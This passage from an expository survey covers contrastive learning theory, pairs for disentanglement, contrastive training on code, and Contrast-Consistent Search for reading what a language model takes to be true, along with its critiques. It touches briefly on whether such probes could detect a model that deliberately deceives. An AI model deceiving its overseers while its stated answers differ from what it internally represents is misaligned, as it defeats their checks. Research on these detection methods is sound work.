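where $L_{\text{pairs}}$ is the lowest training loss that any available encoder reaches. With 100 equally common classes and a training loss of 0.2, the bound is (0.2 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.19. Every mistake costs at least 1, so the classifier is wrong at most 19 percent of the time, on average over pairs of classes.

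The proof replaces $f(x^{+})$ and $f(x^{-})$ with the averages of their classes, which can't increase the expected loss because the loss is convex. In a fraction $q$ of cases, the negative belongs to the anchor's own class, so the two averages are equal, the margin is 0 and the loss is 1. Removing these cases gives the bound.

The guarantee is only useful if the training loss can be made small, and Arora and colleagues show that it sometimes can't be. One of their counterexamples has two classes with two points each. For example, suppose an encoder maps the first class to (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the second to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the simple classifier makes no mistakes. But the second coordinate varies so much within each class that the average training loss is 4.75. An encoder that maps every point to (0, 0) can't separate the classes, but its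 loss is only 1, so training would select it if these were the only two encoders available.

Correct programs would be an extreme case of a class with large internal variation, because they include solutions to every possible task. The theorem also covers only the classes that the pairs are drawn from. If each similar pair is two solutions to the same task, the theorem applies to telling tasks apart, not to telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

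Adding more negatives can make the learned representations worse, because it increases the chance of a collision, where a negative belongs to the same class as the anchor. With 100 equally common classes, the chance of at least one collision is about 4 percent with four negatives and about 63 percent with 100. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, adding negatives stopped helping after a point.

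They tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, with each article as a class. On two-class tasks, classifiers based on class averages identified the right article 97.7 percent of the time, whether the encoder was trained on pairs or on labels. For images, accuracy was 92.0 percent with pairs and 95.9 percent with labels. The gap was larger when classifiers chose among all 100 image categories, a task the theorem doesn't cover. With class averages computed from five labeled images per category, accuracy was 25.0 percent for the encoder trained on pairs and 67.3 percent for the one trained on labels.

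These experiments follow the theory's assumption closely because the researchers used class labels to draw the similar pairs. Real unlabeled pairs follow it less closely. For example, two crops of one photograph show the same dog against the same background, so they are not independent draws from the class of all dogs.

In *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020) train a model to tell whether two half-documents come from the same document. In their simplest case, each document has one hidden topic, and its two halves are independent given that topic. The odds that two halves come from the same document then depend on the probability of each topic given the first half, weighted by how probable the second half is under that topic.

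Suppose there are two equally common topics, sport and finance, and a reference text is 1.8 times as likely as average under sport and 0.2 times as likely under finance. If a new document has a 0.9 probability of being about sport, its odds with this text are 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. Given those odds, solving the equation for the probability recovers the 0.9. With more topics, a linear calculation on the odds for several suitable reference texts recovers all the topic probabilities. The model never sees a topic label, but the result depends on the two halves of a document having nothing in common except their topic.

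### How close is training on pairs to training on labels?

A more recent result makes no assumption about how the data arise. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare two losses. One is a variant of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator. The other uses labels to remove all same-class examples from the negatives, which prevents collisions. For $C$ classes of equal size and any encoder, they prove that

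$$0 \le L_{\text{unlabeled}} - L_{\text{labeled}} \le \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The number $e^2$ appears because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so one exponential can be at most $e^2$ times another. The bound is 0.07 for 100 classes and 0.60 for ten. For two classes, such as correct and incorrect, it is 2.13, which is too loose to be very useful. The formula corresponds to a temperature of 1. By the same argument, a temperature of 0.5 replaces $e^2$ with $e^4$ and raises the bound for 100 classes to 0.44.

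The bound holds for every way of dividing the data into classes of this size, including a random one, so it can't by itself explain why encoders group images of dogs together. The grouping must depend on the images, the crops and the network. Luthra and colleagues also acknowledge that two losses close in value can still lead to different encoders.

In their experiments, labels still helped considerably. With a linear probe fitted on 100 labeled examples per class, encoders trained without labels reached 86.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 61.7 percent on CIFAR-100. Encoders trained with the labeled loss reached 95.6 and 73.7 percent.

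Luthra and colleagues also measured the spread of examples within each class. During training without labels, the total spread relative to the distance between classes fell only moderately, but the spread along the line between two class centres fell by about a factor of ten. A linear probe's accuracy depends mostly on the spread along that line, so a direction can separate two classes well even when neither forms a tight cluster.

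### When do pairs identify hidden factors?

Classes describe an input only coarsely. Researchers who study disentanglement aim to recover each of the factors that produced the input, such as the shape, colour and position of an object in an image. They call the factors identifiable if the data determine them, apart from harmless choices such as order and scale.

Single images are generally not enough, and a simple case shows why. Let two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ each follow a standard normal distribution, and define

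$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal, so an encoder that recovers them describes the images just as well as one that recovers the original factors.

Pairs can distinguish the original factors from their mixtures. Suppose the two images in a pair differ only in $z_1$, by $\delta$. In the original factors the difference is $(\delta, 0)$, but in the mixtures it is $(\delta/\sqrt 2, \delta/\sqrt 2)$, so both change. If most pairs differ in only a few factors, a researcher can look for the description in which few coordinates change, without knowing which factors changed.

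*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that pairs of images can make the factors identifiable even when it isn't known which factors changed, or how many. Earlier methods generally required annotations with this information. The pairs must still share some factors. In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ must also sometimes change separately, because otherwise the pairs can't distinguish them from another mixture of the two. A set of program pairs would have this problem if the bug always came with a different coding style.

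The paper supports the proof with experiments on more than 15,000 models trained across five datasets. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes experiments of this design that trained 6,000 models on pairs and 9,000 on single images. The experimenters made each pair by taking the factors of one image and drawing new values for one or more of them. They chose among the models trained on pairs by how well each reconstructed the images, which needed no labels either.

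*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) shows that pairs sharing one factor may not be enough to learn a consistent code for the others. Pairs of images that show the same car from different views can isolate the car's identity, but the code for the view may have a different meaning for each car. For example, the same value could stand for "facing left" with one car and "facing right" with another. The paper calls this the reference ambiguity and proves that it can occur whenever two values of the varying factor are equally likely.

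Pairs of programs for the same task have a similar structure, with the task in place of the car and correctness in place of the view. The two values of correctness are equally likely if correct and incorrect programs are equally common. The proof is about encoders trained on images, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model that is already trained. But the same problem arises when correctness raises the score along a direction for some tasks and lowers it for others.

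*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies identifiability to language models. It uses pairs of texts that may differ in several unknown concepts at once. The method subtracts one text's embedding from the other's, then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to represent each difference with as few concept changes as possible. If only a few concepts change in each pair, the method provably recovers a vector for each concept, up to order and scale, but someone still has to work out which concept each vector represents.

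Sparsity can separate concepts that PCA mixes. Suppose one concept shifts the hidden state by (1, 0) and another by (1, 1), each changes in half of the pairs, and the order within pairs is mixed. The shifts lie at angles of 0 and 45 degrees, but the first principal component lies at about 32 degrees and matches neither. Adding a second component can't recover both shifts, because PCA's components are always perpendicular. A sparse description that uses one concept per pair recovers both.

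### Contrastive training on code

To make pairs for training an encoder, researchers need to alter an example without changing its important content. Cropping a photograph usually preserves that content, but text is harder to alter this way. Rethmeier and Augenstein (2021) note in *A Primer on Contrastive Pretraining in Language Processing* that a single token can invert the meaning of a sentence, which makes it difficult to automatically produce variations that preserve the meaning.

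Small changes can also alter what a program does, but a program's behaviour is precisely defined, so a tool can apply changes known to preserve it. ContraCode, a method for training encoders on code, applies such changes, for example by renaming variables, and treats the original and rewritten programs as a similar pair. It uses other programs as negatives. An encoder trained this way should learn to ignore names and layout, which are among the incidental differences that make it harder to compare correct and incorrect programs.

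But unrelated programs are easy to reject, often from their vocabulary alone, so other work injects bugs to make negatives that look almost identical to the anchor. For example, changing one character in the program that adds up the odd numbers at even positions can make it start at position 1 instead of 0 and compute the wrong sum.

The InfoNCE formula shows why such negatives are useful. Suppose, before training, the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to its rewritten version, 0.95 to the version with the bug and 0.1 to an unrelated program. With a temperature of 0.5 and the unrelated program as the only negative, the loss is 0.22. Adding the version with the bug as a negative raises the loss to 0.95, and training pushes that version away more than five times as hard as the unrelated program. Rethmeier and Augenstein describe a similar practice for text, where researchers take negatives from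 the same document or paragraph as the anchor.

Neither kind of pair needs a human annotator or a test suite, because a rewritten program should match the original and a program with an injected bug should not. The second expectation can be wrong, since some injected bugs don't change a program's behaviour. The pairs teach the encoder whether two programs do the same thing, but not whether either is correct. An incorrect program still matches its rewritten version, and an injected change could even repair an incorrect program. To judge correctness, a model also has to compare the program with its task.

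The benefit for matching programs is uncertain. In *Evaluating Few-Shot and Contrastive Learning Methods for Code Clone Detection*, Khajezade, Fard and Shehata (2022) studied the task of recognizing programs that do the same thing. Existing models have an F1 score, which accounts for both missed matches and false alarms, of about 95 percent on a standard benchmark. On programming problems not in the training data, and with only a few examples to learn from, performance fell by about 50 percent for Java and 20 percent for C++ and Ruby.

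Meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from a few examples, recovered part of the performance lost on new problems. Using ContraCode as the starting model brought no further improvement. Khajezade and colleagues count programs as similar if they address the same problem, even in different languages. If a dataset built on this rule included failed attempts, training would move their representations closer to those of correct solutions, and the encoder would learn to ignore the difference that a test of correctness needs.

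## Can unlabeled pairs recover what a model takes to be true?

A language model that has learned to imitate human text may repeat a popular misconception even if its hidden states distinguish the true answer from the false one. Burns and colleagues designed CCS to find that distinction without using labels or the model's output. CCS relies on a logical property of truth: "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question, so if the question paired with one answer is true, the question paired with the other is false.

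### How CCS turns two answers into a prediction

For the earlier question of whether 22 + 59 is 237, CCS records the last token's hidden state once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". It does the same for several hundred other questions. It then normalizes the "Yes" states and the "No" states separately, subtracting each group's average to remove the average effect of the answer word and dividing each entry by the group's standard deviation. Burns and colleagues found the subtraction important for CCS to work at all, and the division less important.

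A linear probe then converts each normalized state $\tilde h$ into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the direction $\theta$ and the constant $b$. If $p_Y$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p_N$ the probability for the "No" version, the two losses for a pair are

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl(p_Y - (1-p_N)\bigr)^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p_Y,\, p_N)^2$$

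The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. CCS minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs.

Both losses are necessary. The consistency loss alone would allow a probe to give every statement a probability of 0.5, which doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. With only the confidence loss, the probe could give every statement a probability of 0, labeling both answers to every question false.

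A small example shows how the sum rules out both. Suppose that the normalized hidden states have only two entries. The first depends on truth and the second on the topic of the question, so the "Yes" version of the sum is (−1, 1) and the "No" version is (1, 1). With $b = 0$, three settings of the probe give these losses:

| Direction $\theta$ | $p_Y$ | $p_N$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
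|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): ignores both entries | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, −3): reads the topic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.002 | 0.82 |
| (3, 0): reads the entry that differs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If a probe gives both versions the same probability $p$, its loss is $(2p-1)^2 + p^2$, which is at least 0.2. An average loss under 0.2 therefore means that the probe separates at least some of the pairs, and a researcher can check this without labels. The loss doesn't identify the property that separates them, and it doesn't determine the sign of the direction, because (−3, 0) swaps the two probabilities and has the same loss as (3, 0).

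To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of how probable "Yes" is:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p_Y + (1 - p_N)\bigr)$$

In the third row of the table the average is 0.05, so the answer is "No", which is right because the sum is 81. The average exceeds one half exactly when $p_Y$ is greater than $p_N$. Because the constant $b$ cancels, this happens exactly when $\theta \cdot (\tilde h_Y - \tilde h_N)$ is positive, so every prediction depends only on the sign of this dot product. Sorting pairs by their first principal component works the same way, so CCS and PCA can differ only in the direction they use.

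### The experiments of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models current at the time and on ten datasets covering review sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and whether one sentence implies another. They turned every task into a choice between two answers and used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, fitted the probe on 60 percent of them and tested it on the rest.

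They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the model itself considers more probable. Models often favor one answer word regardless of the question, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until both answers come up equally often. A linear probe fitted with labels served as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in percent, and includes PCA on the difference vectors:

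| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on differences | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 90.7 |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 points on average, but by only about 2 points without T5. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. The labeled probe was 12.5 points better than CCS, so the hidden states contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS didn't recover.

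Burns and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa that had already received further training on labeled sentence pairs, because zero-shot prompting needed it. CCS can work without this training. On Amazon reviews, it reached 93.7 percent accuracy with a DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The prompts in that test put the answer in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the last token was unreliable and reached only 71.6 percent.

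To see if CCS would still work when a model's output is wrong, Burns and colleagues placed questions with absurd answers before the real question. In one answer, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. If CCS only recovered the model's output, its accuracy should have fallen too.

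The added text substantially lowered the accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues also found that correct answers in the added text had a similar effect to incorrect ones, so the text may have confused the model instead of leading it to imitate falsehoods. The 83.8 percent comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. When they applied CCS to the decoder, which produces the output, the added text lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, about as much as it lowered zero-shot accuracy. The experiment shows that an early stage of the network can retain information that later stages lose. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether CCS can detect a model that deliberately deceives.

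Burns and colleagues also fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. A probe fitted on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent, slightly more than probes fitted on the dataset they were tested on. This suggests that sentiment, news topics and common-sense questions share a direction related to correct answers. But they chose the sign again for each test set, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the same end of the direction means "true" in every dataset.

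CCS often needed few pairs and sometimes did well with only one, although results with one pair varied widely between datasets. For this test, Burns and colleagues used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset. Finding that prompt requires labels, so a user without labels might need more pairs.

### Using logic to find the true group

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that CCS fits its probe without labels but needs them to measure accuracy. Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance the datasets and to decide which side of the probe to count as "true", reporting whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on each test set. Taking the higher accuracy inflates the score by chance only slightly. On 400 test questions, random guesses would average about 52 percent instead of 50. The greater concern is that a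 user without labels would need some other way to decide which side means "true".

Burns and colleagues propose joining two statements from opposite groups with "and", which must produce a false sentence, and with "or", which must produce a true one. Using both sentences shows whether a probe puts every compound sentence in the same group.

The probe will make mistakes, but the method can still work. Suppose the probe correctly sorts 71 percent of both simple and compound statements, its errors are independent, and half of the simple statements are true. Two statements that it puts in different groups then differ in truth only 59 percent of the time, but their conjunction is false about 79 percent of the time, because it is also false when both statements are false. The probe can also missort the conjunction, so each conjunction indicates the right sign about 62 percent of the time. A majority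 vote among 101 conjunctions is right more than 99 percent of the time.

However, if the probe sorts conjunctions no better than chance, adding more votes doesn't help. The proposal therefore depends on whether a direction found on simple statements also works on compound ones.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Its abstract gives no accuracy for this step, so it is weak evidence that the method chooses the right sign. *CCS on compound sentences*, a post describing about 500 evaluations, is more directly relevant. In Llama 2 70B, probes fitted on simple sentences seemed unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa, but there was some transfer in the newer Llama 3 70B. The conjunction method may therefore work better in more capable models, though two models are too few to show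 a trend. When labeled questions are available, using a handful of them is still the safer way to choose the sign.

### How much of the work do the pairs do?

Scott Emmons, an AI researcher, argued that CCS succeeds mostly because of its contrast pairs, not its losses. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), he pointed out that standard unsupervised methods were 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS on the same pairs. PCA on the differences averaged 69.2 percent and a second clustering method averaged 69.8 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS.

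The second method, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the difference vectors form two tight groups. It splits their scores $s$ at zero and minimizes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s \mid s<0) + \mathrm{Var}(s \mid s \ge 0)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Suppose four difference vectors have scores of −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 along one direction and −6, −2, 2 and 6 along another. The ratio is 0.02 for the first direction and 0.4 for the second, so this method chooses the first. PCA chooses the second, because its variance is about 20 times as large. Neither method uses negation or probability, yet both performed nearly as well as CCS. This is less surprising given Belrose's decomposition, which shows that the variance of the differences already increases with confidence and consistency.

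The 97 percent figure overstates how close PCA comes to CCS, for two reasons. First, guessing gives 50 percent on these datasets, so the fair comparison is of points above chance. PCA scores 19.2 points above chance and CCS 21.2, a ratio of 91 percent. Second, the average leaves out T0, where PCA reached only 58.9 percent while CCS reached 77.6. T0's earlier training on the datasets gives its own answers an unfair advantage, but comparing CCS and PCA on T0 is still fair because both use the same hidden states. With T0 included, CCS averages 72.3 percent, bimodal salience search 71.0 and PCA 67.5. These results still support Emmons's point about the value of the pairs, but they give less support to using PCA on them.

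Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the losses by removing each in turn. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well, with accuracies between 87 and 100 percent. Without the consistency loss, accuracy was still 81 to 100 percent. Without the confidence loss, it fell to between 60 and 70 percent. They then used other means to block the solution in which every probability is 0.5, but this didn't restore the accuracy, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that solution.

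Their explanation is that a probe becomes confident by using a direction along which the hidden states vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the hidden states. If truth causes much of the variation, such a probe will find truth whether or not it is also trained for consistency. This supports Emmons, because the way the pairs are constructed makes the hidden states vary so much with truth.

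Consistency matters more when the differences between paired examples vary more along some other feature than along truth. Schouten and Bloem also read the hidden state at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer. On three of their nine datasets, the accuracy of PCA on the differences then fell to between 51 and 56 percent, while the median accuracy of CCS stayed between 92 and 98 percent. The difference vectors in those three datasets still contained information about truth, since the second or fourth principal component sorted 92 to 97 percent of the examples correctly, but the first component captured a different distinction.

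One alternative they propose keeps only the consistency term of the variance decomposition, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of the two members. Suppose truth gives the members scores of +1 and −1, in either order, while an incidental feature gives each member +3 or −3 independently. The variance of the difference is 4 for truth and 18 for the incidental feature, so PCA selects the incidental feature. The consistency term is 2 for truth and 0 for the incidental feature, so the alternative selects truth. On the three datasets where PCA failed at the full stop, this method reached 93 to 99 percent.

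It also has an exact solution, whereas the result of CCS depends on its random starting values. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49 to 90 percent over 30 starts. Burns and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. But if other properties also differ within the pairs, the probe with the lowest loss may not find the direction of truth. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the direction that Schouten and Bloem's method ranked first corresponded to whether an answer described something good or bad.

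### From yes-no questions to rankings

Many properties come in degrees, so researchers may want to rank items instead of sorting them into two groups. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted CCS to tasks such as ordering countries by size. They call the adapted method Contrast-Consistent Ranking (CCR).

The simplest version applies CCS unchanged to the two possible answers to questions about whether one country is larger than another. Eight countries produce 28 such questions, so a single list can supply a whole training set. But the number of prompts grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The answers can also be circular, with Russia larger than Canada, Canada larger than China and China larger than Russia.

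A cheaper version uses one prompt per country, such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. The probe reads the hidden state at the blank and gives the country a score between 0 and 1. Sorting by these scores always produces an order without circles. For two items with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, one of the losses is

$$\min\bigl(\max(0,\, s_A - s_B + m),\; \max(0,\, s_B - s_A + m)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is a margin. The first term is small if B ranks above A and the second if A ranks above B. Since nobody knows which is right, the loss takes the smaller of the two. It simplifies to $\max(0,\, m - |s_A - s_B|)$, so it only asks that the two scores be at least $m$ apart. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 cost nothing, while scores of 0.5 and 0.45 cost 0.15.

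Another version, based on the triplet loss, encourages a third item to be closer to one of the two than to the other by at least the margin. A third version uses the whole list at once. For four items, it gives each item four scores, one for whether the item reaches each rank. All four items should reach the first rank, three the second, two the third and one the fourth. The consistency loss encourages those totals, and the confidence loss pushes every score toward 0 or 1.

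Stoehr and colleagues tested these methods on six collections of ranking tasks. Some tasks required facts, such as the sizes of countries, and others required reading a text, such as ordering five product reviews from negative to positive. With DeBERTa and GPT-2, which each have little more than 100 million parameters, CCR ranked items better than prompting the same model did. The triplet version was the best on average. With MPT-7B, a much larger model, the gap narrowed, but CCR still did at least as well as prompting. The advantage may be greatest for small models whose hidden states contain information that they can't output.

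Stoehr and colleagues count an order and its reverse as the same, which raises chance accuracy more for short rankings than for hundreds of yes-no questions. If each list may be reversed separately, a random order of five reviews has about 66 percent of its pairwise comparisons right on average, so an accuracy of 66 percent would be no evidence of knowledge. A comparison between methods is still fair if both get this allowance.

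The pairs in the simplified version also control for less. A yes-no pair repeats the question and changes only the answer, but prompts about Canada and China differ in everything the model represents about the two countries. Only the wording of the prompt favors size. The simplified loss doesn't include it, so a direction that spreads the countries out by population or wealth could satisfy the loss equally well. A pair of programs for the same task is more like a pair of countries than a yes-no pair, because the programs can differ in many ways.

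Stoehr and colleagues consider CCR less exposed to this problem than CCS, because they want accurate rankings and don't claim to have found the model's knowledge. They fitted probes on some ranking tasks and tested them on others from the same collection. The probes transferred best between similar tasks, as with scales of adjectives and sets of reviews, and did only somewhat worse than probes fitted with labels. A probe that relied on an accidental property of one list would be unlikely to transfer this way, but one that relied on a property that usually accompanies the intended one could.

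## Which difference does an unlabeled contrast find when there are several?

Changing the answer to a question can change more than whether the statement is true, and CCS and PCA may then sort the pairs by one of the other differences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this happens in practice. They support this with two theorems about the CCS loss and with 2023 experiments in which they changed the text of the pairs.

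### Any yes-no feature can reach the lowest loss

The first theorem is that for every yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains a number, there is a probe that sorts questions by that feature and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

Two questions are enough to see why. "Is 22 + 59 equal to 237?" and "Are cats reptiles?" both have the answer "No". One probe gives true statements a probability of 1 and false ones a probability of 0. Another ignores truth and accepts "Yes" whenever the question contains a number:

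| Question and answer | Truth probe | Number probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is 22 + 59 equal to 237? Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 equal to 237? No | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? No | 1 | 1 |

Both probes give one version in each pair a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, so both have a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible. But the number probe gets the sum wrong, and reversing its sign makes it get the cats wrong instead.

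The general proof works the same way. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p_Y = h$ and $p_N = 1-h$. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl(h - (1-(1-h))\bigr)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The second loss is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The probe's estimate for "Yes" is the average of $p_Y$ and $1-p_N$, which is $h$, so it answers "Yes" exactly when the question has the feature. The proof works for any such feature, including whether the question has an odd number of letters. Real probes can only approximate this one, because the function that produces their probabilities never reaches 0 or 1.

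The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any division of the questions into two groups, there is another probe that has the same loss and sorts the questions by that division. This new probe subtracts both probabilities from 1 wherever the original gives the unwanted answer. For example, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.3 and 0.8. The pairs sum to 0.9 and 1.1, which are both 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss stays the same.

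This theorem requires a small correction to the confidence loss. The original version counts only probabilities near 0 as confident, so the change in the example would raise the loss from 0.04 to 0.09. Farquhar and colleagues use a version that also counts probabilities near 1, in both their proof and their experiments.

The theorems don't show that CCS finds such probes. They allow a probe to assign any probability to any question, while CCS fits a linear probe to hidden states, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary feature. This restriction can be weak on the training pairs. With 600 pairs and hidden states of 4,096 entries, a linear probe has more weights than hidden states to fit, so it can usually produce almost any division of those pairs. But a probe that fits an arbitrary division won't necessarily sort new pairs by the same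 feature.

Many probes have low loss, so the result depends in practice on which one training reaches. Farquhar and colleagues expect training to reach the probe for the most prominent feature, which could be truth or something else.

### Adding random words and opinions

To test this, they used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions) and the larger Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS, PCA on the difference vectors, and k-means, which splits these vectors into two groups around two centres. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results instead of only those from the probe with the lowest loss.

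The first experiment used two versions of each film review, one with the answer "positive" and one with "negative". After the answer, the experimenters added the word "Banana" to both versions of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both versions of the rest. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy, but others that differed only in their starting values did not.

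This is a harsh test, because the added word comes last and the experimenters read the hidden state of the last token. Even so, PCA and k-means still found the right topic with Chinchilla on DBpedia, a dataset of short texts on 14 topics. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected by the added word. The result therefore depends on the model and the dataset, as we would expect if the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent.

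The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment poorly. One statement of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and the original T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 needed several.

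Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears both in Alice's opinion and in the answer, so we can't conclude that they found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When Alice says "positive", the match is in the "positive" version, and otherwise it is in the "negative" version. The matching version therefore comes first in half of the pairs, so centring removes none of the variance due to the match.

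The hidden states could still contain the right answer when an unlabeled method misses it. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a labeled probe to check, but reported its accuracy on the training examples, which can be high for any labels if the probe has enough weights. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, where they repeated both experiments with Mistral-7B and tested on separate reviews. A labeled probe reached 94 percent accuracy with the random words and 85 percent with Alice's opinion, while CCS reached 53 and 56 percent.

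### Why shared words don't always cancel

Both versions of a review end in the same random word. Subtracting one version's representation from the other's removes the word's effect if the word adds the same vector to both. Laurito and colleagues explain that part of the effect can survive because a model may also represent combinations of features, such as a particular answer together with a particular ending.

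Suppose that truth contributes +1 or −1 to the difference vector along the first axis. Along the second axis, the change of answer word contributes 5 if the prompt ends in "Banana" but only 1 if it ends in "Shed". Four pairs then have the difference vectors

$$(1, 5), \quad (-1, 5), \quad (1, 1), \quad (-1, 1)$$

Their mean is (0, 3), and centring leaves (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, −2). The variance is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so PCA separates "Banana" from "Shed". Centring removed the average effect of the answer word, but not the part that depends on the ending. An incidental feature can therefore make a contrast find the wrong difference even if the feature is identical in both members of every pair.

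### Implied opinions and prompt wording

Datasets rarely contain an opinion stated as plainly as Alice's, so the third experiment only implied hers. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, named the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues then added a new text without stating her opinion. About half of the new texts were about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were accurate on both kinds of text.

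This is the weakest of their results. The instruction-tuned T5 didn't show the effect, and the original T5 performed poorly on other topics even with the ordinary prompt. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the DBpedia result with three other models, on which standard CCS was highly accurate.

The fourth experiment compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, with no added distraction: a plain one, one with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and one that described a Professor Smith who had been given those instructions. With Chinchilla, the unlabeled methods did better with either set of instructions than with the plain prompt. The differences were less systematic in the two T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects a model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such details of the prompt.

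The instructions probably change how prominent the right answer is in the model's representations, rather than whether it is available there. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CommonClaim, another dataset with many misconceptions. PCA's accuracy rose from 66 percent with the plain prompt to 79 percent with either set of instructions, and CCS's rose from 66 percent to between 73 and 76 percent. A labeled probe reached 81 percent with all three prompts, which suggests that the information was about equally available each time.

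Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods would. Two independent methods that are each 80 percent accurate, for example, would agree 68 percent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues see the extra agreement as a sign that the negation requirement in CCS adds little. But both methods use the same hidden states and should get many of the same questions wrong, so some extra agreement would occur anyway.

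Farquhar and colleagues expect future unlabeled methods to have similar problems, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe. Any consistent set of beliefs passes a consistency test, no matter who holds it. Burns suggested in 2022 that a model has few enough of these truth-like features that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many for that, including the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous individuals, but neither side has counted them.

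### When most answers are the same

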